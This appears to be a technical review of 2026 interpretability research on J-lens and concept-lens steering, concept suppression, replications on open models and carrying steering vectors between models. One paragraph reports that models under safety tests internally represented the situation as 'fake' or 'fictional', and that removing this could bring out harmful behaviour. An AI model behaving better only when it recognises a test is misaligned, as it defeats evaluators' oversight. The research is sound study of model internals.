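In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) encountered the apple problem with Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built to be interpretable from the start. It is a diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in blanks within a block instead of going strictly from left to right. Before the unembedding, a concept module splits the state into a weighted sum of concept directions and a remainder. The module uses 33,732 labeled concepts and about 101,000 unlabeled ones that the model learned by itself.

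Everything after this module is linear, so each concept's contribution to each logit can be computed exactly. A concept with activation k_c and direction K_c contributes k_c (K_c · u_t) to the logit of token t. This requires no backward pass, because there are no layers between the module and the unembedding, so the token's output-side gradient is its unembedding vector u_t.

The group wanted to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing. Subtracting its contribution from the logits lowered publishing words as intended, but it also raised "problem" and "breakpoints", whose unembedding vectors happen to point away from the concept. Such words can dominate the generated text. The group therefore added the gate, which lowers only words whose vectors point toward the concept and leaves the logits of "problem" and "breakpoints" unchanged.

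The difference can be large with a full vocabulary. Raising an unrelated word's logit by 8 multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about 3,000. With the gate, the word gains only its share of the probability that the suppressed words lose. But if the alignments of unrelated words are scattered around zero, roughly half are slightly positive, and the gate lowers those words a little too.

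The full suppression method also subtracts the concept's direction from the hidden state, at every layer from a chosen one onward and at every position still to be filled in. This subtraction has no gate, so it could still promote words that point the other way. Madsen and colleagues scale each concept's push so that the largest logit increase it can cause equals a fixed target, but subtracting the direction can raise a word's logit by more than that. If the best-aligned word has an alignment of 2 and the worst has −3, subtraction raises the worst-aligned word one and a half times as much as it lowers the best-aligned one.

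The publishing example shows that the gate fixes a real problem, but it is only one concept. The paper's steering benchmark covers 72 concepts but measures amplification, so we can't tell from it how often plain subtraction promotes unrelated words or how well suppression works across concepts.

Guide Labs had tried suppression on the same model earlier in the year. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, set a concept's activation to zero inside the module. This changes each logit by −k_c (K_c · u_t), which removes exactly what the concept contributed. A word like "breakpoints", whose logit the concept had lowered, would rise by only that amount. Nguyen's example is a prompt about a landlord who won't return a deposit. The model normally continues it with advice about lawyers and mediation, and the aim was to stop it from mentioning tenant–landlord law at all. The post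 reports scores only for adding concepts, measured over 100 of them.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that concept control reduced the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29% on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Guide Labs says this was a bigger reduction than fine-tuning a Llama model of similar size on 10,000 examples achieved. Concept control here combines suppression with response steering, which copies the concept activations of a refusal such as "I cannot help with that" onto any prompt. Response steering could account for most of the drop by itself. The test used only harmful prompts, so it wouldn't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless ones.

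### Suppressing ten words at a time

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used projection on a much larger scale. At every position in a chosen range of layers, they found the ten J-lens vectors most strongly present in the state and removed the state's projection onto each. They did not remove vectors for words among the model's ten most likely outputs in a normal run, so the test targeted words the model was using internally rather than words it was about to write. They called the ablation light, medium or heavy depending on how many layers it covered.

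Ablation most clearly damaged answers to questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the one about the legs of the animal that spins webs. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of these correctly, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. In ordinary text, the same procedure changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions.

Fourteen tasks gave a broader picture:

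- Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and extracting answers from a passage were essentially unaffected, even by heavy ablation.
- Trivia questions without answer options, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and multi-step questions fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
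- Grade-school math problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse and classify text, but has trouble forming an abstract picture of the context and using it to produce something new. The math result supports this, because both conditions used the same problems and differed only in the written steps, which presumably reduce the need to hold intermediate results in the state.

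The contrast between MMLU and trivia is harder to interpret. Both test knowledge, but MMLU lists the possible answers, and the model only has to pick a letter. In a free-form trivia answer, the important word may come several tokens in. Until the model is about to write that word, it isn't among the ten most likely outputs, so the procedure doesn't protect its vector. Some of the decline on trivia may therefore come from removing the answer itself rather than the reasoning behind it.

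These results also show a side effect that the overlap between gradients doesn't predict. When the ablation changed a prediction in ordinary text, the model usually stayed fluent but wrote something more generic. In one passage, the right continuation depended on the nationality of a botanist for whom a species was named, and in another, on the topic of a clinical paper. Removing words related to that background made the specific continuation less likely and raised words that would suit almost any similar text. The later layers predict these generic words when they lack the background information, so the words that rise don't need to be opposed to the suppressed ones.

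Suppression can also change the style of a whole answer. The researchers asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness and removed ten J-lens vectors per position in layers 38 to 54. The models used far less language about feelings and sensations, and their writing became more mechanical, while random changes of the same size had little effect. The same happened when the models described another person's experience, such as someone opening a letter after years of silence. The quality of their stories fell only slightly, so the change wasn't just a general loss of writing ability.

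In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behavior that the model had not otherwise shown. Suppressing "fictional" just to keep the word out of a text might therefore also change how the model behaves.

### Why a concept can outlast its word

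Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 40%, "large" 30% and "small" 30%. If we push "big" down to almost zero without changing the other logits, "large" and "small" rise to about 50% each. The total probability of words meaning "big" falls only from 70% to about 50%.

The same applies inside the model, where a concept usually appears as a group of words. After the model read "shark" at the start of a list, its lens reading already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Removing the vector for "shark" would leave most of that group in place. To change the antonym that a model gave for the Chinese word for "small", Gurnee and colleagues replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer". The model then answered with the Chinese word for "long", so vectors for English words can affect their translations. A list of words to suppress should probably include different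 forms and close synonyms, although each added vector has its own side effects. In the toy model, projecting out both Paris and Berlin removes the entire state, and all three words get 33%.

Later layers can also restore what an earlier projection removed, which is a good reason to repeat the projection over a range of layers. Gurnee and colleagues saw this happen when they steered with only the part of a concept vector outside the J-lens directions.

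The model can use some information without the word's vector. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers about a passage, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and could still notice a French sentence inserted into it. *J-Space*, a commentary on the research, suggests that the model has two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only the one used for explicit reports and flexible reasoning.

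An experiment with line lengths supports the same conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of a fixed width and replaced every number from 40 to 49 in the J-lens coordinates with the corresponding number from 60 to 69. When asked how long a line was, the model changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it continued the text, it kept breaking lines at the original width, and number words were almost entirely absent from the lens. The model was tracking the length in some other form, so suppressing number words wouldn't remove that information.

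Telling a model to avoid a word can keep it out of the text while making it more active inside the model. In another test, the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. When they didn't mention the concept, it almost never appeared in the lens. It appeared more often when they told the models to ignore it, and more often still when they asked the models to think about it. "Don't think about" was less effective than "ignore" at suppressing the concept.

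Combining such an instruction with projection in earlier layers might make the model more likely to write the forbidden word. In one example task, the model needed a concept's J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but needed only those in late layers to name it.

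## July–October 2026: Repeating the method on open models and extending it to longer phrases

On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the much simpler logit lens. One independent replication scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's own top prediction for the next token. Across 60 prompts, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2-Small. It gave that token a median rank between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens gave it a median rank in the thousands in early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two. On GPT-2-Medium, which has 355 million parameters, the two lenses practically tied at one of the 23 layers, and the logit lens did better at the rest.

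This agrees with the original paper, in which the Jacobian lens was also usually worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token. Gurnee and colleagues claimed that it was better at finding unstated intermediate words, but the GPT-2 test didn't measure that or involve any steering. The Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions, so it should do relatively well on tokens a few places ahead. In GPT-2-Small, however, it gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did, which counts against the method.

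Too little data is an unlikely cause, since refitting on 150 texts instead of 30 changed almost nothing. A programming error is also unlikely, because the derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network to within one part in a million. The choice of positions mattered more. The first few positions in a text often have very large activations and attract attention whatever the text is about. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but that was still far behind the logit lens.

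The weighting of positions is probably a large part of the explanation. In a 128-token text, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs in the average (1.6%) match a position with itself, so a state's direct effect on the next token has little weight. A separate experiment on GPT-2-Medium is consistent with this explanation. The model's strongest Jacobian directions had about ten times the gain of the direct path through the residual stream, and they favored grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, which the logit lens uses, to the Jacobian improved next-token agreement at every layer. At layer 12, the mixture scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

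The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2, where it works unusually well. Model size matters too. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, found that the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In the 7-billion version, the Jacobian lens's top word matched the model's prediction 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. Small models can still give useful readings, though. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, reports six successes out of six in a readout test on a 0.8-billion-parameter model.

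### Readouts on Qwen and Gemma

*JLence* also covers Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" close behind. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Jacobian lens already ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it around 50,000th or lower in the middle layers.

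Neel Nanda, who reviewed the original paper at Anthropic's request, worked with two collaborators to try the method on a larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, July 2026), the lens found the English words behind non-English prompts and the correct spellings of mistyped words. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda thinks the cause could be a weaker model or mistakes in the replication.

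Nanda expected false positives and recommended the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In a reply to the review, a reader reported using a ready-made Qwen2.5-7B lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, not clearly better than a simple word-count method at 0.690. It stayed near chance on controls with nothing to detect, so false positives were not the main problem in this test.

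### Swaps worked, but they spilled over

The steering results are more mixed. *JLence* swapped the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" in the middle layers and asked about France. As a control, it applied the same swap to a question about Germany's capital.

| Model | France's continent after the swap | Germany's capital after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Asia 70% | Berlin fell from 48% to 0.8% |
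| Qwen2.5-7B | Asia 90% | Beijing stayed at about 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Asia 96% | Beijing 72% (Berlin had 58% before) |

The swap changed all three models' answers about France's continent, but it also changed two models' answers about Germany. A possible reason is that the vector for "France" partly represents European countries in general. The swap formula pushes a state more strongly the more of the source word's vector the state contains, so it would also push a state about Germany toward China.

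Nanda's swaps had a weak but positive effect when the model had to name something it was thinking of. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. This doesn't support the finding in Claude that later layers compute a new answer from the new intermediate. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in a simple way.

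*JLence* didn't reproduce the selective effects that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about the language of a passage, but it also made the model continue the passage in French. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 directions derived from the Jacobian lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for random directions. *JLence* counts this as a failure. However, removing the Jacobian directions lowered simpler abilities by only 17.4%, compared with 42.9% for random ones, which hints at the original pattern. The experiment also removed the same 40 directions everywhere, while Gurnee and colleagues chose ten words' vectors afresh at each position, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

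### Cleaner vectors in early layers

In Claude, it wasn't clear whether the model or the method caused the noise in early layers. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (August 2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, showed that the method was at least partly to blame. They changed three rules in the backward pass:

- They treat the divisor in each normalization as a constant.
- They freeze the factor by which an activation function multiplies its input, as Golden's detached Jacobian does.
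- Where an MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the state, they give each half of the credit. For x · x at x = 3, the output is 9, but the ordinary derivative times x is 18. Halving it gives 9.

On the word "sushi" in a question about a capital city, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens (J-lens) showed it at layer 14. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. Blank and colleagues also removed each lens's vector for the intermediate word on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens vector lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens vector.

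The R-lens vector is no longer a true gradient, so it isn't the best direction for a very small push. But ablation is a large change, because it removes everything a direction contributes. Frozen factors are designed to account for whole contributions, which may be why the R-lens did better here.

### What the computation costs

Row i of the Jacobian for one text comes from summing coordinate i of the final state over all positions and differentiating that sum with respect to a small vector δ added at every position of the layer. The shared δ makes the gradient a total over all pairs of positions. A separate δ at each layer gives row i for every layer in one backward pass. For Qwen2.5-7B, the whole matrix takes 3,584 backward passes per text.

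Implementations differ in how many early positions they skip. Nanda skipped four, and *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* skipped 16. The number of texts has a larger effect on computing time. Processing 100 texts with GPT-2-Medium took about 40 minutes on one mid-range data-center graphics card. Nanda's group needed about an hour to process four texts with Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, on eight top-end cards. At that rate, the original 1,000 texts would take more than ten days, so the group used only 25 for its main replication on Qwen 3.6.

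A few texts are enough if the strongest effects are similar across texts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found some evidence of this similarity in open models, where the lens's main directions behaved more consistently across held-out texts than random directions did. Early layers still need more data. On GPT-2-Medium, the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts and about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many texts to reach the same accuracy.

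There are also ways to avoid computing the full matrix:

- *JLence* approximates Jh for a particular state h by running the model with a small step forward and backward along h and comparing the results. The error was 0.5–2% with a suitable step, but on Gemma 2 9B it rose to 33% when the step was too small, because of rounding. This is enough to read a state. It doesn't give the vector Jᵀu that steering toward a word requires.
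- *jspace-lenses* uses random vectors. For a vector r of random signs, one backward pass gives Jᵀr, and the product r(Jᵀr)ᵀ equals J on average. The lens for Qwen2.5-7B used 32 such vectors and 1,000 texts.

Giving each text its own 32 vectors would take 32,000 passes, and the random error in a typical word's vector would be about a third of the vector's length. The same number of passes would give the exact Jacobians of about nine texts. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were nearly as good as a thousand, so using random vectors may not reduce the number of passes needed.

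*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes using only the pairs of positions with the largest derivatives, and treats the rest as noise. This could make the vectors cleaner, but separating the pairs takes extra passes, whereas the usual method adds them all up in one. Some of the largest derivatives may also come from the early positions that others deliberately leave out.

In the week of the original release, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* added ready-made lenses for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, so many users don't need to compute their own.

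### Concepts longer than one token

Every J-lens vector belongs to a single token, so there is a vector for "black" but none for "black hole". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would get the same sum. Barez and colleagues also list the single-token limitation in their survey.

Which phrases are single tokens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's group found them in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. When the group subtracted the vectors for these tokens, Qwen praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The group chose this example by hand, but it also found that subtracting these vectors reduced such behavior more than subtracting the comparison vectors did.

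Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, built vectors for whole phrases (Xijie Gong is not the Gong of *Signal in the Noise*). Their Concept Lens first uses a token from an ordinary lens reading, such as "black", as a clue, and has the model complete it into candidate phrases. It then makes a vector for each candidate:

1. Put the phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris.
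2. Record the states at several positions in the sentence about France. Those words never change, so differences between recordings come from the phrase.
3. Center each state by subtracting the average state for that position.
4. Pool the results into one vector, v_c, with a weighted average. The group set the weights beforehand so that vectors for single-token words would agree with their J-lens vectors.
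5. To use the phrase at another layer, find the vector v there that minimizes ‖J_s v − J_c v_c‖² + λ‖v‖².

J_c and J_s are the averaged Jacobians at the original and new layers. The first term penalizes differences from the original effect on the final state, and the second penalizes the vector's length. An effect that the new layer produces with strength σ keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of its size. With λ = 1, an effect of strength 3 keeps 90% of its size, and one of strength 0.5 keeps 20%.

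The method uses gradients only in steps 4 and 5. The vector is a difference between activations, so it lacks a gradient's first-order guarantee, but for single words it ends up close to the gradient. The group split 500 ordinary words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and built a vector from each pair of pieces. For at least 98% of the words, the J-lens vector closest to the built vector, out of all 500, was the original word's. Averaging the vectors of the two pieces identified the original word in at most 67% of cases.

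### Swapping one phrase for another

For the steering test, Gong, Huang and Wang wrote 1,200 pairs of questions, where answering each question involves an unstated phrase as an intermediate step. They removed the direction for one question's phrase at the last 12 positions of its prompt and added the direction for the paired question's phrase at the last few. They set the strength of the addition from the model's state on the paired question rather than tuning it for success. A swap is clean if the new answer enters the ten most likely tokens and the old one leaves.

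| Model | New answer in top ten | Clean swap | Clean swap, Template Lens | Clean swap, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5% | 38.2% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.0% | 44.2% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6% | 41.9% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.6% | 15.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.2% | 59.0% | 9.8% | 0.8% |

The vectors clearly beat random directions. Most of the effect came from adding the new phrase, since removing the old one alone brought the new answer into the top ten in only about 4–5% of trials. The result was weakest on Qwen3.6-27B, where Nanda's swaps also had little effect. The success rates aren't comparable with those Gurnee and colleagues reported for two-step questions, because reaching the top ten is easier than reaching first place, which they required. The experiment also didn't test the J-lens vector of each phrase's first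 token alone, so some of the success might come from "black" without "hole".

The Template Lens in the table is an extension that Gurnee and colleagues had proposed, and it uses a fixed list of concepts. In Gong, Huang and Wang's version, each concept's vector comes from the model's states at the end of 200 texts that the concept would naturally continue. They subtract the overall average and correct for variation that all the texts share. The list contained only 25.7% of the phrases in the test questions, but when a phrase was on it, the Template Lens ranked it in the top ten 77–91% of the time. Despite this, it performed poorly in swaps. This may be because the correction is a standard way to build a good detector, and a direction that detects a concept well can still work badly for adding that concept to the model's states.

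Gurnee and colleagues' other extension, the Oracle Lens, uses additional models trained to turn an activation into a free-form phrase and back. It needs no list, but Gong, Huang and Wang estimate that preparing it for one layer takes 2,000–4,000 hours on an A100 graphics card. They estimate 20–30 hours for the Template Lens, plus $1,500–2,000 in fees for generating texts. The Concept Lens took 0.1 hours for Qwen3.6-27B, given an existing Jacobian lens.

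### How large a push changes an answer

In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (October 2026), Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues measured the smallest push along a J-lens vector that changes a model's answer. They found the word that most often ranked first in the lens reading just before the answer, across the last ten layers. They then pushed the state along that word's vector in all ten layers, both forward and backward, and raised the strength in steps of 0.01 until the meaning of the answer changed. At a strength of 0.01, the added vector is 1% as long as the state. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so a strength of 0.05 can add up to roughly half the state's length after ten layers.

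Wrong answers were easier to change. On trivia questions, changing Llama-3.1-8B's answer took an average strength of 0.151 when the answer was right and 0.047 when it was wrong. The difference went in the same direction for all three models on all five sets of questions, but the strengths needed for right and wrong answers overlapped a lot. A randomly chosen wrong answer needed less strength than a randomly chosen right one 56–75% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

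The threshold adds some information to ordinary measures of confidence. For Gemma on trivia questions, combining it with the agreement among ten sampled answers raised the score for detecting errors from 0.653 to 0.752. But on medical questions, adding it to the model's token probabilities made detection slightly worse for all three models.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on facts about selected people, places and other subjects. Llama's accuracy on questions about them rose from 11.1% to 55.4%, and its average threshold rose from 0.042 to 0.060. Llama's threshold fell slightly for subjects left out of the training, but Qwen's rose almost as much for those subjects (by 0.016) as for the trained ones (by 0.018), so most of Qwen's increase probably didn't come from learning the facts.

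Because of these differences, steering at one fixed strength will change some answers and not others, even on similar questions. The threshold is the lowest strength at which either adding or subtracting the word's vector changes the answer, so we can't tell from a low value which of the two did it.

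## November 2026: Predicting side effects and carrying vectors between models

If the gradients of two words point in similar directions, a small push toward one word should also push the model toward the other. Murphy and Brostow compared this prediction with measured side effects, using J-lens vectors (gradients averaged over many texts). They also tested whether one model's vectors can steer another model.

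They used base models, which have had no chat training, from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. For most models they averaged the gradients over 256 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens, and lenses from separate halves of the passages agreed almost perfectly. The words came from a list of 13,369 common English words, each a single token in all five families' vocabularies.

### Steering a model with its own vectors

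Murphy and Brostow tested the J-lens vectors of 300 words in 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They scaled each vector to the median length of a state, added it about halfway through the model at nearly every position of 16 new passages, and ranked the word against a fixed list of 1,500 candidates. In 18 of the models, 92–100% of the words became the top candidate. In Qwen3-8B, 52% did, but this rose to 98.7% when they steered at 73% of the model's depth.

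This is harder than steering a request to name a sport, because nobody chose the passages to suit the words. But the push was very strong, with the added vector as long as the state itself. The candidate words also excluded very short words and function words like "the", so the steered word didn't have to outrank the most common tokens.

### A table that predicts side effects

The inner products of all pairs of J-lens vectors form a table called the Gram matrix. In the toy model, the gradients are (1, 1.5) for Paris, (1, 1) for Berlin and (−1, 0) for apple, which gives this table:

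| Steer toward | Paris | Berlin | apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3.25 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Berlin | 2.5 | 2 | −1 |
| apple | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each row shows how the logits change when we add that word's gradient once. Adding Berlin's gradient raises Paris's logit by 2.5 and Berlin's by only 2. No other vector of the same length would raise Berlin's logit more, but Paris's gradient is longer and points in almost the same direction, so Paris's logit rises faster. Adding a word's gradient can therefore raise another word's logit more than its own, so the success rates of 92–100% were not guaranteed.

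For a real model, the prediction is

Δz_t ≈ (αr / σ) × (v_t · v_s) / ‖v_s‖

where s is the steered word, t is any other word, r is the median length of a state, and σ is the divisor in the final normalization. The strength α was 1 in these tests. One matrix multiplication gives the predictions for every pair of words, without any steering.

Murphy and Brostow measured changes in log-probability. Before comparing them with the table, they subtracted each row's average to remove the shared change in log Z, and each column's average because some words rise more than others whatever the target is. This leaves the part of a side effect that is specific to the pair of words.

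The predicted and measured side effects had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.70 across the 19 models. This correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. When the researchers shuffled the words, the correlation fell to 0.01–0.04.

A correlation of 0.70 is high for such a strong push. If the added vector is at right angles to the state and equally long, it turns the state by 45 degrees, and a straight-line estimate could easily fail over that distance. But the square of 0.70 is 0.49, so the table accounts for only about half of the variation in the rankings. Because this is a rank correlation, it measures how well the table predicts the order of the side effects, not their size.

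The table is the same for every text, so it can only predict average side effects and would miss the link between "spider" and "8" in a question about legs. All of these tests used positive strengths. With the signs reversed, the table should predict which words rise when we suppress a word, such as "breakpoints" in Steerling-8B, but nobody has tested this with J-lens vectors.

### Why similarity fails for behaviors

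Comparing vectors predicts side effects much less well for behaviors than for words. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for behaviors such as thoroughness from differences between average activations. They steered three models with about 50 of these vectors each and had another language model score the responses on 67 behaviors. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

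Side effects can depend on which of two behaviors we steer. In 18–26% of the pairs of behaviors that clearly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects correctly in such pairs.

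Opposite signs are possible because a vector that promotes a behavior need not be the gradient of that behavior's score. Suppose we steer toward behavior A with (1, 0) and toward B with (0, 1), while the gradients of their scores are (1, −1) for A and (1, 1) for B. Each vector raises its own behavior's score by 1, but steering toward A also raises B's score by 1, while steering toward B lowers A's by 1. When we steer with a J-lens vector, that vector is also the gradient of its word's average score, so to first order two words always affect each other's logits with the same sign.

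Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how the steering vector will have changed by a later layer, then applying a separate detector for the other behavior at that layer. Their method correctly predicted whether a behavior would rise or fall in 68–78% of the large side effects it flagged.

### Carrying a vector into another model

To steer one model with another's vector, researchers need a map between the two models' coordinates. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) had already carried steering vectors between models by relating their unembedding vectors, for example from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion one. Murphy and Brostow related the J-lens vectors instead, and asked whether a rotation was enough. A rotation keeps every length and angle the same. (They also allow reflections.)

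Suppose a second toy model has the gradients (−1.5, 1) for Paris, (−1, 1) for Berlin and (0, −1) for apple. From Paris and apple alone, we can work out that a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), takes the first model's gradients to the second's. The same turn also takes the first model's Berlin gradient to the second's. Both models have the same Gram matrix, so steering toward Berlin has the same side effects in both.

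For real models, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words in both models and subtract each model's average vector.
2. Find the rotation that best lines up the two sets. If the rows of X and Y are the vectors of the two models, compute the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ and use R = UVᵀ.
3. Rotate the vector of a word that was not among the 6,000, and add it to the second model, called the receiver.
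4. Compare the changes in 2,499 other words with the changes that the receiver's own vector for that word causes.

The test covered 300 words, none of which shared a stem with a word used for fitting. It included 56 pairings of models from different families. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the receiver's own side effects.

| Map | Halfway through the model | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
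| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with each model's axes rescaled | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between unembeddings | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation achieved 92% of the correlation of the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the vectors. Rescaling each model's axes by how much its own vectors vary closed most of the gap, so the gap exists mainly because models spread their vectors by different amounts in different directions.

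The rotation promoted the target word better than the linear map did. Halfway through the model, the word became the top candidate in 95.5% of cases with the rotation, 91.7% with the linear map, and 98.2% with the receiver's own vector. In late layers, the rotated vectors raised the word's log-probability by an average of 17.6, which multiplies a probability by more than 40 million. These are very strong pushes, and gentler ones might show larger differences between the methods.

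The unembedding control replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix, as the logit lens does. Its score is not fully comparable, because Murphy and Brostow compared the control's vectors with the receiver's unembedding vector instead of its J-lens vector. The scores differ most clearly in early layers, at 20–33% of the model's depth, where linear maps between J-lens vectors scored 0.85–0.86 and maps between unembeddings scored 0.44–0.48.

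The researchers ran another control to measure how much of the agreement comes from training the layers. They compared models' tables of cosines between words using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two tables are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. In late layers, models from different families scored 0.78 on average. Unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64. With the trained unembeddings kept but all the layers reset to random weights, the score was 0.57. It stayed well above zero because residual connections pass the state through untrained layers almost unchanged, which leaves each J-lens vector close to its unembedding vector. Much of the agreement is therefore already present in the unembedding vectors, and the trained layers add to it.

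The CKA scores also rose with model size, mostly below a billion parameters. That trend needs some caution, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibration largely removes CKA's growth with size. It doesn't remove the growth in another measure, the share of nearest neighbors that two models have in common. Murphy and Brostow found that this measure also rose with size, so the trend is probably not just an artifact of CKA.

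J-lens vectors are not unusually easy to transfer. Vectors made by averaging a model's activations at the end of texts that finish with a given word transferred slightly better, scoring 0.81 with a rotation and 0.89 with the best linear map.

### What the fitting data has to cover

A map between models may fail on material unlike the data used to fit it. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* tested linear maps between the activations of 11 models, in 110 pairings. The directions it transferred include one that scores candidate answers by how likely they are to be correct and one that detects positive sentiment in reviews.

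The correctness direction kept 77% of its benefit on TruthfulQA but only 16% on ARC, a set of science questions, when the map was fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions. Adding unlabeled candidate answers to the fitting data raised these figures to 98% and 88%. The original data included 600 ARC questions, but without the answers that the direction has to score.

The sentiment detector was 81.7% accurate with the general map. Adding 256 unlabeled reviews raised its accuracy to 89.6%, essentially the same as the receiving models' own detectors. With a map fitted only on grade-school math problems, it was 57.5% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

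Murphy and Brostow's 6,000 words cover the common English words they tested well, but a rotation fitted on them might do worse for punctuation or code. In a separate experiment with chat models, they fitted a rotation on activations for single words and used it to transfer vectors for seven character traits from one model to another. The transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

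### Why the angles mean something

Two sets of vectors have the same Gram matrix exactly when a rotation takes one set to the other. The success of the rotation and the agreement between side effects are therefore the same finding. But this only makes sense if the angles between a model's gradients are a real property of the model, which they wouldn't be without normalization.

If we doubled the first coordinate of every state in the toy model and changed the later layers to halve it again, the model would give the same answers. But the first coordinate of every gradient would be half as large, so the inner product of the Paris and apple gradients would change from −1 to −0.25. Steering along the new Paris gradient would therefore have different side effects, even though the unsteered model behaves identically.

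RMSNorm rules this out because it divides each state by a measure of its size. The states (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. RMSNorm then divides them by different amounts. Later weights can halve the first coordinate again, but no single matrix can undo the different divisions for every state. Murphy and Brostow prove that only rotations, possibly combined with uniform scaling, leave the model's function unchanged. LayerNorm also allows one kind of shift, which doesn't affect J-lens vectors.

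Normalization gives each model well-defined angles, but it doesn't explain why two models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that models learn similar relations between concepts because their training data describes the same world. They leave tests of this idea to future work.

A rotation also allows the same rule to carry both detecting and steering directions between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares directions for detecting a concept with directions for steering toward it, and uses a different rule to transfer each. If a matrix M carries states from model A to model B, it also carries steering directions, but a detecting direction needs the transpose of the map from B back to A. For example, if M doubles the first coordinate, the steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the detecting direction (1,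 1) becomes (0.5, 1) so that it gives the same reading on the transferred state. The two rules give the same result when M is a rotation, which is convenient for J-lens vectors because they serve as both detecting and steering directions.

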